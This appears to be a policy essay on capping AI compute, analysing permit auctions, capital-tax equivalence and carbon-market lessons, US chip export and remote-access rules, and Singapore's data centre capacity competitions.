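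The dividend depends on the same forecast. Paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $12 trillion, more than twice what the federal government collected in 2025. Robot permits alone would cover this if the number of robots grew from 20 million to 80 million in a year and each new one needed a $200,000 permit. But a robot would have to be extremely useful for anyone to pay that much for permission to build it.

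Permit revenue can also fall much faster than the value of the machines. In the chip example, if the value of the last chip drops 20%, from $50,000 to $40,000, the permit price halves to $10,000. And if companies buy permits only when they build machines, the government earns nothing more from existing machines, so revenue would collapse when growth stopped, just when the economy was at its largest. Annual permits would avoid this problem, much as a yearly fee for using frequencies brings in steadier revenue than a single auction.

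Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts both the growth forecast and the idea that permit revenue could pay everyone $1 million a year. He also objects to what he calls "state-administered scarcity rents". In a comment under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors replies that cap-and-trade seems "the maximally libertarian way to go about this regulation". This is a fair answer about the choice of companies, since officials would not decide which of them deserved chips. But officials would still set the total, and that limit would create the rent.

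Others worry that the cap is too loose. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought fears that letting compute grow while holding back algorithms would build up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, AI could advance much faster than if there had never been one. A lower cap would reduce this risk but also mean giving up more useful computing.

### Bidding to keep a rival out

An auction gives a permit to the company that will pay the most for it, which is usually the company that can do the most with it. But a permit can also be valuable because it keeps a competitor out. Suppose one company is the only seller of an AI service and makes a profit of 100. A rival needs one more block of permits to enter the market. If it enters, each company will make 40.

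The rival will pay up to 40 for the block. The established company will pay up to 60, because buying the block preserves a profit of 100 that would otherwise fall to 40. It therefore wins the block for slightly more than 40, even if it leaves the permits unused. Customers lose the benefit of competition, and the right to resell permits doesn't help, because the winner doesn't want to sell to its rival. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982.

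The result depends on the two companies earning less together than one earns alone. If their services were different enough for each to make 60, the rival would pay up to 60 and the established company only up to 40. The result also depends on how many blocks are for sale. If there were two and the rival could enter with either, the established company would have to buy both for slightly more than 40 each. It would let the rival in rather than spend over 80 to protect a profit of 60.

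Regulators have had to consider this when selling spectrum, because only a few useful blocks are available in each city. From 1994 until 2003 the FCC limited how much spectrum one mobile company could hold in an area. In 2013 the US Justice Department warned the FCC that large operators might bid partly to keep frequencies from competitors. In the incentive auction that followed, the FCC reserved up to 30 MHz in each area mainly for companies that held little low-frequency spectrum there.

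Compute permits would be harder to corner, since the government would sell billions of them and the total would grow every year. A company that bought half the permits one year and none the next would hold only an eighth of them if the total quadrupled. Cornering is most dangerous to companies that want to train the most advanced models, because they may need so many permits at once that a few large buyers can keep them from getting enough, and the five hyperscalers have the money to try.

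Plan A nevertheless predicts that power will spread. According to Astral Codex Ten, it forecasts that by 2035 about ten AI companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. This forecast depends partly on another rule requiring companies to publish their algorithms, and on other countries receiving a share of the compute. Selling permits to the highest bidder would not produce this result by itself. A limit on how many permits one company could hold would support it more directly, as the FCC's limit did for mobile operators.

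### A capital tax with a dividend

Growiec and colleagues conclude that Plan A's permits are equivalent to a tax on capital (here, compute and robots) combined with a basic income. In the first chip example, a permit costs $20,000 and the last chip earns $50,000, so the permit works like a 40% tax on those earnings. Because the owner pays before the chip earns anything, the tax is harder to evade than one on profits, which a company can move abroad or hide in its accounts. This holds only if inspectors watch the special economic zones closely.

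The researchers compare this policy with others in a future where AI does all essential work. Software is easy to copy, so they expect physical capital, including chips and robots, to become the scarce factor and eventually to receive nearly all income. The inequality of people's incomes, measured by their variance relative to the average, is then proportional to

(1 − τ)²

where τ is the tax rate on capital. At 40% this comes to 0.36, so inequality is 64% lower than without the tax. That assumes that the government hands all the revenue back in equal amounts and that owners do not respond by investing less.

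The permits would not change who owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues contrast them with universal basic capital, which would give everybody a share of the capital and the income from it. They suspect that owners who pay a capital tax would lobby to make the basic income grow more slowly than their profits. A dividend from permits would face similar pressure, and its recipients would have no shares to fall back on.

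The equivalence holds only while the government knows what chips cost and what they are worth. Suppose it imposes a 40% tax instead of a cap, and the cost of a chip falls from $30,000 to $20,000. Companies will build chips until the last one earns $33,333, which leaves $20,000 after tax. On the figures in the table, they would build about 1.56 million chips. A cap would keep the number at 1 million, and the permit price would rise to $30,000.

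The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between a cap and a tax depends on whether it is worse to get the quantity or the price wrong. If the harm rises sharply once the quantity passes a certain point, a government should fix the quantity and let the price move. If the harm rises gradually, a tax is usually better, because it doesn't force companies to meet a fixed limit at any cost. Plan A aims to prevent a sudden loss of control, so a cap suits its purpose. But nobody knows where the dangerous point is, and as better algorithms do the same work with fewer chips, a cap on chips would control the danger less precisely.

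### Dividing the cap between countries

Spectrum regulators can mostly avoid arguing about national shares, because countries such as the United States and China can each use the whole range of frequencies at home. Countries need to coordinate mainly near borders and for satellites. Satellites are a partial exception, since international plans from 1977 onwards reserved some orbital positions and frequencies for individual countries. Under a worldwide cap on compute, by contrast, every permit for a chip in China would leave one fewer for the rest of the world.

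There is no obvious way to divide the permits. If they were divided by population, China would get about four times as many as the United States. If they were divided by the compute that companies owned at the end of 2025, five American companies would get about 14 times as many as all of China's together. The choice of rule therefore changes the ratio between the two countries by a factor of more than fifty. If both countries' caps then quadrupled every year, the initial ratio would last as long as the agreement did.

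A share based on existing compute would also reward countries for building quickly before the count. China would probably want a late count if it expected to catch up, while the United States would want an early one. Robots would make the bargaining harder because China is stronger in making them and the two sides would have to agree on what qualifies as a robot.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having almost no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a discovery that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic points out that international agreements usually exist to replace such contests with rules. The objection concerns decisions about AI research, but it applies at least as strongly to national shares, which are worth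 trillions of dollars in the scenario. If talks over permits fail, each country can destroy the other's data centres.

One of the scenario's authors replied that even an agreement with little structure would be better than none, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure. The author also argued that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal. That may lead that country to negotiate, but the country that is ahead will have less reason to accept equal shares.

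The history of climate agreements is discouraging. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries limits based mostly on their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine received far higher limits than they needed, because their industries had shrunk since then. The United States never ratified the treaty, and China had no limit under it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up on dividing a fixed total and let each country choose its own target. Plan A could not work that way, because either superpower could choose a target that gave it the lead.

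### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose a more modest cap. It would cover only inference, because they think a limit on training would harm research. Companies above a certain size would receive yearly allowances, which they could use, sell or save for later. A company that used more than it held would pay a heavy penalty.

Bornstein and Bedi argue that the race to use ever more chips shuts out universities and small companies and wastes energy. They estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily requests use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours and emit 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day. That averages 35 megawatts, a small fraction of the tens of gigawatts that AI compute draws worldwide. Efficiency alone has not stopped total AI emissions from rising, even though Google, as the paper notes, cut its emissions per request more than 30-fold.

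The allowances would be free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would move abroad if they had to buy them. One way to share them out is grandfathering, which gives each company a fixed fraction of its past use and so favours those that were wasteful before the system began. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, which European and Californian carbon markets use for many industries. Each company receives

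A = O × B × C

Here A is the company's energy allowance, O its output in FLOPs, B the energy a reasonably efficient company would need per FLOP, and C an adjustment that is normally 1. The regulator can raise C for a company that uses clean power or lower it for one that has broken the rules. If the company actually needs E units of energy per FLOP, it can run A/E FLOPs without buying more allowances.

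Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing a year. One uses 8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per unit and the other uses 12, for an average of 10. The regulator sets the benchmark at 90% of the average, or 9 kWh per unit, as California has done for some products. Each company then receives permits for 100 × 9 = 900 kWh. The efficient company needs 800 and can sell the other 100. The inefficient one needs 1,200 but has 1,000 after buying those 100, enough for about 83 units. Unless they become more efficient, the two companies have to cut their combined computing from 200 units to about 183.

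The two companies used 2,000 kWh before and now have allowances for 1,800. If the regulator repeated the calculation every year from the previous year's figures, the industry's energy use would have to fall by 10% a year. Computing could grow only to the extent that efficiency gains more than offset that fall. This would severely limit such a fast-growing industry, and a regulator would probably relax the requirement.

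Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling spare allowances. However, the formula gives a company with 1% of OpenAI's output only about 1% of its allowances, so a start-up would have little to sell. It also might not be more efficient than the largest companies, which design their own chips and data centres. Google's 30-fold improvement suggests that these companies are good at saving energy. If so, the small companies would end up buying allowances from the large ones.

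The cap is also poorly targeted as an environmental measure, because it limits computing rather than emissions. A chip that runs on wind power needs as many allowances as one that runs on coal, unless the regulator corrects for this through C. In Europe and California, power stations already need carbon permits. If data centres there use less electricity, the power stations can sell the permits they save to other polluters, so total emissions may hardly fall.

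### Would companies compute less?

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a mathematical proof that companies would use fewer FLOPs under their system. Without it, a company chooses the amount of computing x that maximises

u = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

The first term is the cost of errors in the AI's answers, which falls as the company uses more compute, at a rate that depends on k. The constant a is the cost of each FLOP. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

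Now the company receives allowances for F FLOPs and can trade them at a price b. If it sells y of them, it maximises

u = −x⁻ᵏ − ax + by, where x + y ≤ F

Each FLOP now costs a plus b, where b is the price the company could have got for the allowance. The best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller whenever b is above zero. For example, if k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the system and 5 with an allowance price of 0.03.

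That answer does not depend on F, the number of free allowances. A company that receives 10 units uses 5 and sells 5, while one that receives 2 units uses 5 and buys 3. As with Coase's two radio stations, the initial allocation of rights affects only who pays whom. Free allowances therefore benefit companies financially without weakening their incentive to use less computing.

But the proof assumes that allowances have a fixed price above zero. In a real market the price would depend on how many the regulator issued. Suppose all companies are like the one in the example and each receives 10 units. At a price of 0.03, every company wants to sell 5, so there are no buyers and the price falls to zero. They all go back to using 10. The price would stay at 0.03 only if each company received 5 units, in which case they would have no reason to trade. So the cap causes the reduction, and the proof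 shows only that companies use less of something when it costs more.

Bornstein and Bedi's simulations suggest that some companies would gain from the system. In the example, a company's u is −0.20 without the cap. With the cap, it is −0.10 if the company receives 10 units and −0.25 if it receives 5. But the company that receives 10 can sell its spare units only if others are short. If every company receives 5, all of them are worse off than without the cap, although there may be benefits that the formula for u leaves out, such as cleaner air.

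The model also covers only one year, so it omits a problem with the allocation formula. Under benchmarking, a company that computes more this year receives more allowances later. The efficient company in the earlier example uses 8 kWh of allowances for an extra unit of computing but later receives 9 kWh. Unless the benchmark or the price falls soon, it gains from computing more than it otherwise would. The formula for u also leaves out payments from customers, though a company serving twice as many people has a good reason to use more FLOPs even if each answer is no better.

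### What carbon markets suggest

The main argument for auctioning permits comes from Europe's carbon market, which started in 2005. Governments gave power companies nearly all their allowances free. The companies still raised electricity prices, because burning coal used up allowances they could have sold. The extra money customers paid went to shareholders. Since 2013, most European power companies have had to buy their allowances.

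The same would happen with chips. If a company received 1,000 of the $20,000 permits free, the government would be giving it $20 million, and the company would have no reason to charge its customers less. The American government once gave away spectrum licences in a similar way. In 1989 a partnership won a free cellular licence for Cape Cod in a lottery and soon sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million.

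Free allowances do make companies less likely to fight the law or to leave. A government could start with them and move gradually to auctions, as Europe did for power companies. Plan A needs them less, because the two governments with the most advanced AI industries would impose the cap together.

Europe also struggled to set the right cap. In the first three years, emissions were a few per cent below it. The price of an allowance reached about €30 in April 2006 but fell almost to zero by the end of 2007, partly because companies could not save allowances for the next period. Forecasting errors for compute would be much larger. If a cap rose fourfold in a year and demand rose only 2.6-fold, more than a third of the permits would go unused. California limits this problem by setting a minimum price at its carbon allowance auctions, and a compute regulator could do the same.

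The comparison with carbon is weakest when the aim is safety. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, so a government can let companies trade permits without caring who ends up with them. The danger from chips can depend on who holds them. If fifty hospitals each sold permits for 2,000 chips to one AI developer, the total number of permitted chips would stay the same, but the developer could train a single model on 100,000 chips.

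The government could issue separate permits for training and inference, or require approval for large trades. Officials would then have to decide what each user could do with its share, as spectrum regulators did before they allowed flexible use. A hospital with spare permits might not be allowed to sell them to the company that could use them best.

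## US export rules and computing power that crosses borders

A company that cannot get a permit for a chip at home may be able to rent one abroad. Mobile operators cannot do the same with spectrum, because a frequency in Lyon cannot serve a customer in London. Plan A avoids this problem by having the United States and China impose their cap together, but the United States has set most of the rules for the international chip trade by itself. In January 2025 it announced a limit on chip exports to most countries, which a new administration dropped four months later. A narrower rule took effect in November 2026 and covers chips abroad that do a large amount of computing for Chinese companies.

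### How countries share the spectrum

Nearly every country belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Its members revise a treaty called the Radio Regulations at a conference every three or four years. The treaty's central table lists the services, such as broadcasting, mobile telephony or radar, that may use each frequency band up to 275 GHz.

In ITU terms, an allocation opens a band to a service, an allotment reserves a channel for a particular country or area under an agreed plan, and an assignment allows one station to transmit. National governments make the assignments. When India decides which company gets a mobile band in Delhi, it doesn't need anyone's consent, as long as the stations don't cause harmful interference to foreign stations that follow the treaty.

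Cross-border interference is a problem in places like Detroit and Windsor, Canada, which face each other across a river. Neighbouring countries usually agree on a maximum signal strength at the border, or divide the band near it into blocks on which one side or the other has priority. If Mexico leaves a band idle, American operators gain no extra capacity in Chicago. At most, stations in southern Texas get slightly better reception. Satellites are an exception, because a government that files for an orbital position loses its claim if no satellite is using the frequencies within seven years.

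The ITU cannot fine anybody, but governments mostly comply with its rules because a country that interferes with its neighbour's stations can expect the same in return. Compute lacks this safeguard because one country's chips do not interfere with another's.

But a broadcaster can also move abroad to avoid US regulation. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who advertised implants of goat testicles as a cure for impotence. Brinkley got a Mexican licence and built a much more powerful station just across the Rio Grande, from which he still reached American listeners. At first he sent his programmes to the transmitter by telephone line from the United States. In 1934 Congress made it illegal to supply such a station from a US studio without a permit, so Brinkley switched to recordings. The station closed only in 1941, when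 an agreement among the North American countries on sharing AM frequencies took effect.

### How far away a chip can be

Chips are easy to ship. A server with eight H100s contains about $200,000 worth of chips and weighs roughly as much as two people, so freight adds almost nothing to its price. Customers can also use the chips remotely over a network, though distance matters more for some jobs than for others.

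A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. Mumbai and Chicago are some 13,000 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply take at least 0.13 seconds, and longer in practice because cables take detours. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot to write an answer will hardly notice the delay. Distance matters even less for training, because the customer delivers the data at the start and collects the model at the end. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each is a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a line that carries 10 billion bits a second.

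A self-driving car or a factory robot needs answers faster than they can arrive from another continent. The law also requires some hospitals and government departments to keep their data in the country. A training cluster can be far from its owner, but its chips are hard to spread across distant sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange adjustments about as large as the model every few seconds, and each exchange would take 13 minutes over that 10-billion-bit-per-second line. Some methods need fewer exchanges, but they make training less efficient or harder to manage.

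The largest training runs, which worry governments most, are therefore among the easiest computing jobs to move abroad. A government that wants to control them has to track either the chips or the customers who use them.

### An allotment of chips for every country

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to the whole world in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, gave its official reasons in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It wanted the training of the most advanced models to stay in the United States and closely allied countries, while American AI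 spread through the rest of the world under security conditions.

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the three groups of countries. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS would refuse licences by default. Every other country was in Tier 2 and got a numerical limit.

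BIS measured the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs 16-bit operations about half as fast, so its TPP is almost the same, and a manufacturer cannot change the figure by quoting the speed at a different precision. The rule applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some less powerful chips with high performance for their area, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

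Each Tier 2 country could receive up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027. Some exports did not count towards this total, and some companies had separate limits.

| Recipient | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Company based and operating in Tier 1 | None, if it certified how it would use the chips | No limit |
| Single buyer outside Tier 3 with a small order | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
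| Tier 2 country | 790 million TPP over three years | 50,000 |
| Tier 2 country whose government gave security assurances | 1.58 billion TPP over three years | 100,000 |
| Approved company based in Tier 2 | A separate limit for each country | Up to 320,000 |
| Approved American company | At least 50% of its chips in the United States, at most 25% in Tier 2 and 7% in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on its total |

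The figure of 320,000 comes from Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The rules also exempted chips moving through the supply chain, such as those going to a factory for assembly.

The percentages in the last row allowed large companies to place many chips abroad. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in a single Tier 2 country, more than that country's whole allotment, and they would not have counted towards it. *The Closing Window to Win*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that saw merit in this, says the rule kept American and allied firms the preferred builders of data centres. So the limits affected who would own the compute in a country more than how much the country could host.

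The US chip limits are the closest any government has come to an international allotment of compute, with a stated amount for each country in a common unit. ITU members agree on their spectrum allotments, and each government decides which stations may use its share, whereas the United States set the chip allotments alone and also decided who could use them. BIS would have approved export applications for each country until the country's limit was reached and refused the rest, so India's share would have gone to the earliest importers, whether or not the Indian government approved of them.

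The allotment was also the same for every Tier 2 country, which came to one H100 for every 8 people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would have drawn 70 megawatts, less than the 100-megawatt data centre in the example of a city's 2% condition. Its share of the world's AI computing power would also have shrunk quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, 50,000 H100s were about 0.75% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024, and 0.25% a year later. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), as reported by the market research firm TrendForce, noted that better hardware would in effect shrink the limits. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so the same allotment would cover only about 22,000 of them.

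### Why the rule did not last

The chip and cloud companies protested first. NVIDIA called the rule misguided and praised earlier governments for not dictating how companies sell mainstream computers. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft warned that Tier 2 customers would look elsewhere and that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Both companies stood to lose sales, which is a reason to examine the argument but doesn't refute it.

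In the short run China had little to offer these customers. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year and that most would stay in China. The warning is more convincing over a longer period, because a country that expects to hit an American limit in 2027 has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier available, even one with worse chips.

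The rule also did diplomatic harm. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's examples of partners in Tier 2 included Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Israel and India. Poland and Greece share a single market with Germany, which was in Tier 1. A Polish company could have rented chips in Frankfurt without using any of Poland's allotment, except for the largest training runs, which the rule reserved for Tier 1 customers. For most purposes, then, the limit would have meant fewer data centres in Poland, but not less computing for Polish companies. That is still a loss to a government that wants the investment, and an odd restriction to place on an ally.

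The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to create a two-tiered world order, and argued that it would probably fail and might backfire. The think tank CNAS (2025) supported the rule's security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. But it also urged the government to make any revised rule simple enough to enforce. Enforcing the original rule would have been a serious difficulty because BIS would have had to keep running totals for well over a hundred countries, plus separate ones for the approved companies in each.

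On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It did not formally do so until November 2026, but it never enforced the limits in the meantime, so the predictions of both critics and supporters remain untested.

### From shipping to renting

Restrictions older than the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in force after BIS rescinded it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the guidance that BIS issued with the rescission, including advice to companies on keeping chips from being diverted to forbidden buyers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a Chinese company has needed a licence since November 2023 to receive advanced AI chips, even at a data centre outside China, and BIS repeated this requirement in May 2026.

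In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for sales of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The change mainly benefited Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an exporter must show that the total processing performance (TPP) it sends to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. This limit rises as its American sales grow, unlike the fixed allotments of the Diffusion Rule.

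Renting was still largely outside the rules. BIS had advised in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A Chinese developer that could not get a licence to own H100s in Malaysia could legally rent them there from somebody else. The official aim of the new rule, stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to bring the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's new official term for AI.)

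*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or has a parent headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. Officials will decide each application on its merits. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

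According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, which would use only a little over a megawatt. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would take slightly more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European AI Act. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so 500 chips in Brazil and 500 in Malaysia can count as a single data centre with 1,000 chips.

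TPP measures speed, so the threshold by itself does not account for how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 700 chips for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one with 1,000 chips for a day gets 24,000 chip-hours and exceeds it. The threshold is a sensible way to find clusters that could train a large model, but it is a worse measure of inference, because a company can spread inference over unconnected sites.

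The licence requirement can also apply after delivery. If a data centre operator bought its chips for European customers and later wants to rent a large number of them to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk restrictions on future shipments. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

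Chinese online shops and social media companies can still rent chips to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption resembles the ITU's practice of opening a band to some services and not others. However, a television transmitter in a radar band is easy to detect, while the owner of a data centre may not be able to tell whether a customer is using the chips to recommend videos or to train a model.

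CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the 2025 rule as turning a simple line around China and a few other countries into a sweeping framework. The 2026 rule returns to something closer to that line, but draws it around companies as well as territory. It works much like Congress's 1934 response to Brinkley, when the transmitter was out of reach in Mexico and the law could restrict only the supply of programmes from the United States. In BIS's case, the customer is out of reach, so BIS restricts the supply of chips to whoever serves that customer.

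### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion weights by the end of 2026, but one of the sources said the new rule could delay it until at least the first quarter of 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a possible lag of up to nine months behind competitors, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gives an even more pessimistic outlook.

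These forecasts date from the first days of the rule, and the worst of them assume a complete cut-off. BIS may grant some licences, and smaller rentals don't need one. The reports also combine the rule's effects with those of OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.AI's model was already late, partly for that reason, before the rule existed. In the same week Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size. If that is right, better design can make up for some of the missing chips, as it does with a domestic compute threshold.

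The chips have not stayed idle. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 had fallen 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. One month's price change could have several causes, but one would expect prices to fall for the remaining customers when a group of large ones has to leave the market.

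Congress may go further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* by Introl, a company that installs data centre equipment. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access itself. The November rule affects remote access only by controlling the export of chips and their transfer abroad, so it does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio. In early December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, and legislators were waiting to see whether President Trump would support them.

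### Control through the supply chain

American law can reach a data centre in Malaysia because so few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. Because almost every stage involves American software and equipment, the United States claims the right to regulate foreign-made chips. No government has comparable power over radio, since factories in dozens of countries can build transmitters.

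The short life of chips adds to this power, because a foreign data centre that ignores BIS will need new chips within a few years.

It is hard to say how long the advantage will last. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that it will not be permanent, because China has begun a huge effort to make its own chips, and smugglers and front companies have repeatedly got around the controls. Some critics add that the controls themselves encourage the Chinese effort. They are partly right, but the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency before 2022 and has itself discouraged large companies from buying Nvidia's chips. At least for now, restrictions on chipmaking equipment probably slow Chinese production more than the extra demand for Chinese chips speeds it up.

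China can also weaken the controls by using a larger number of less powerful chips, if it has enough electricity. Even Huawei's 200,000 chips in 2025 would in theory have been enough for several clusters, each as powerful as 32,000 H100s, which can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Connecting so many chips and keeping them running is difficult, and the same chips were needed for many other purposes. Still, the controls are unlikely to prevent one very large training run. They do more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can try and how many customers they can serve.

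### If one country caps compute at home

A country without leverage over the supply chain is in a much weaker position. Suppose its companies want to use 100,000 chips, but its government sells permits for only 60,000. Work for 70,000 of the chips could move abroad for an extra 20 cents per chip-hour, and work for the other 30,000 has to stay because of delays or data laws. If no work could move, companies would pay $1 per chip-hour for a permit.

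Companies that can move their work abroad won't pay more than 20 cents for a permit. The 30,000 chips that have to stay get permits first, and the other 30,000 permits go to companies that could just as well leave, so the price settles at 20 cents. The remaining 40,000 chips run in another country. Over a year the government collects about $105 million instead of $526 million, and its companies use as much compute as they would have without the cap.

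The price can rise above 20 cents only if the government issues fewer than 30,000 permits, because then companies whose work cannot move have to compete for them. These companies might be hospitals and factories, which are probably not the users the government was worried about.

Whether the relocation matters depends on the purpose of the cap. If the government wants to protect its power grid or water supply, moving the 40,000 chips abroad is a success from its own point of view. If it wants to collect scarcity rent, it can charge only for the advantages of being in that country. If it wants to prevent dangerous training runs, the cap has achieved very little, because the runs are easy to move and a dangerous model can do harm from anywhere.

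The government could try to extend its rules to its companies' activities abroad, as BIS now does with Chinese companies. The European Union does something similar with carbon by charging importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and some other goods, starting with goods imported in 2026. A similar rule for computing would require companies to hold permits for the chips they rent in other countries as well as for those at home. Officials could check this against the invoices of a few hundred large customers. Counting the chips behind a foreign chatbot that millions of people use for a few minutes a day would be much harder. A developer that dislikes the rule could also still move its headquarters.

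## Singapore's competition for data centre capacity

Singapore has limited the growth of data centres since 2019. The limit applies to electrical capacity in megawatts, not to chips, and the government has twice held a competition to decide which companies may build. Like a radio frequency, this capacity is scarce in a particular place. A company that wants to run a data centre in Singapore can't use spare electricity in Texas, and if another company takes the last of the capacity at a local substation, it has to go without.

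### From a pause to a contest

Singapore approved 14 data centres with 768 MW of capacity on state-owned industrial land in the five years before February 2021, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years, according to the trade ministry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for data centres and stop their development on state land it had already released. It could do this as a landlord because the state owns most of the land in Singapore, much as the US government can set terms for a data centre at Paducah.

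Power seems to be a tighter limit than land, though officials usually say that both are short. Data centres used 7% of Singapore's electricity in 2020, and W.Media's *Singapore to Lift Moratorium on Data Centres BUT with Prerequisites* gives an estimate of 12% by 2030. A new data centre park on Jurong Island will fit up to 700 MW on 20 hectares, according to Caillavet's *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (2025). At that density, 200 MW needs less than 6 hectares.

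Even the shortage of power is partly a result of policy. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from imported natural gas and could import more, but that would make its climate targets harder to meet. Solar panels cannot make up the shortage, since covering the whole 20-hectare park with them would produce about 6 MW on average.

The pause ended with a pilot competition run by the Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts investment to Singapore, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media. EDB (2022) set out the terms of the pilot, and EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) set out those of the second call. The results are in EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot data centre* and *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026).

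| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Capacity on offer | No total in the terms | At least 200 MW |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | Plans for renewable and new energy sources | At least 50% from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or panels on buildings |
| Strategic aim | A connectivity hub | A trusted hub for AI, with resilient infrastructure |
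| Economic aim | Investment, research and other business activity | The same, plus training and help for local industry |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Provisional awards | July 2023: about 80 MW in total to AirTrunk-ByteDance, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft | August 2026: 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

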